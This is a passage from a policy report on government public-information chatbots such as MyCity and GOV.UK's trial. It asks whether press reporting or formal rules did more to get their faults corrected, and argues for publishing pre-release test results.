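Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council commented on the GOV.UK post that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining why the product was not good enough. He asked why anyone would use a tool that might undermine credibility built up over years. Kuba Bartwicki, the lead designer, replied that accuracy had improved steadily since 2023 and that open testing would help the team find the remaining problems.

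Bartwicki's reply is reasonable for a limited trial whose operator then fixes the problems it finds. Dixon's objection is much stronger against MyCity, which contradicted its own warning.

### Did outside scrutiny do more than rules?

In the cases in the table, press reporting prompted changes. Adams said the repairs to MyCity began when "we took the whole story and we gave it over to the team", THE CITY reported. The RealFood.gov page was changed after reporters sent their questions. No published account of the thirteen cases attributes a change to any of the formal rules above.

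However, the comparison is not a fair test of the rules, because hardly any of them applied. Canada's directive leaves out assistants that only inform the public. The US precautions apply only to federal agencies, so they could not have helped in New York, and they probably do not cover question-answering. The EU's disclosure duty began only in August 2026. The cases show that rules written for decisions did not control advice, but a rule requiring tests of automated advice still might.

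The record also favours the press, because reporters publish the faults they find, which makes their successes easy to count. A report also doesn't necessarily cause the changes that follow it. For example, Canada's tax agency was already preparing to replace its chatbot, Charlie, when the auditors' results came out.

Another objection is that successful prevention leaves no incident to count. Suppose a rule makes ten services test their assistants before launch, and each service removes 25 of its assistant's 30 serious faults. Reporters later find five of the remaining 50, and the services correct those too. A list of public incidents would include the five faults corrected after press reports but omit the 250 removed through the required tests.

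This objection is sound, but it can excuse any rule, because a rule that produced only paperwork would leave the same empty record. Outsiders could tell effective rules from ineffective ones only if services published how many faults they found before release, how serious they were and whether the repairs worked. Alaska's errors are public because the developers gave a talk about them, and Mitoyo's because councillors from another city visited and wrote down what they heard. Canada's directive already requires departments to publish the expert reviews of their decision systems, or a summary, and it could require the same for assistants.

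America.gov may provide a better comparison in 2027. If it takes applications as planned, the high-impact precautions will probably cover those applications but not the assistant's ordinary answers, so one operator would be running both under different rules. Testers could measure errors in each part before and after the change, though they would have to allow for the extra care any team is likely to take with a form that affects someone's benefits.
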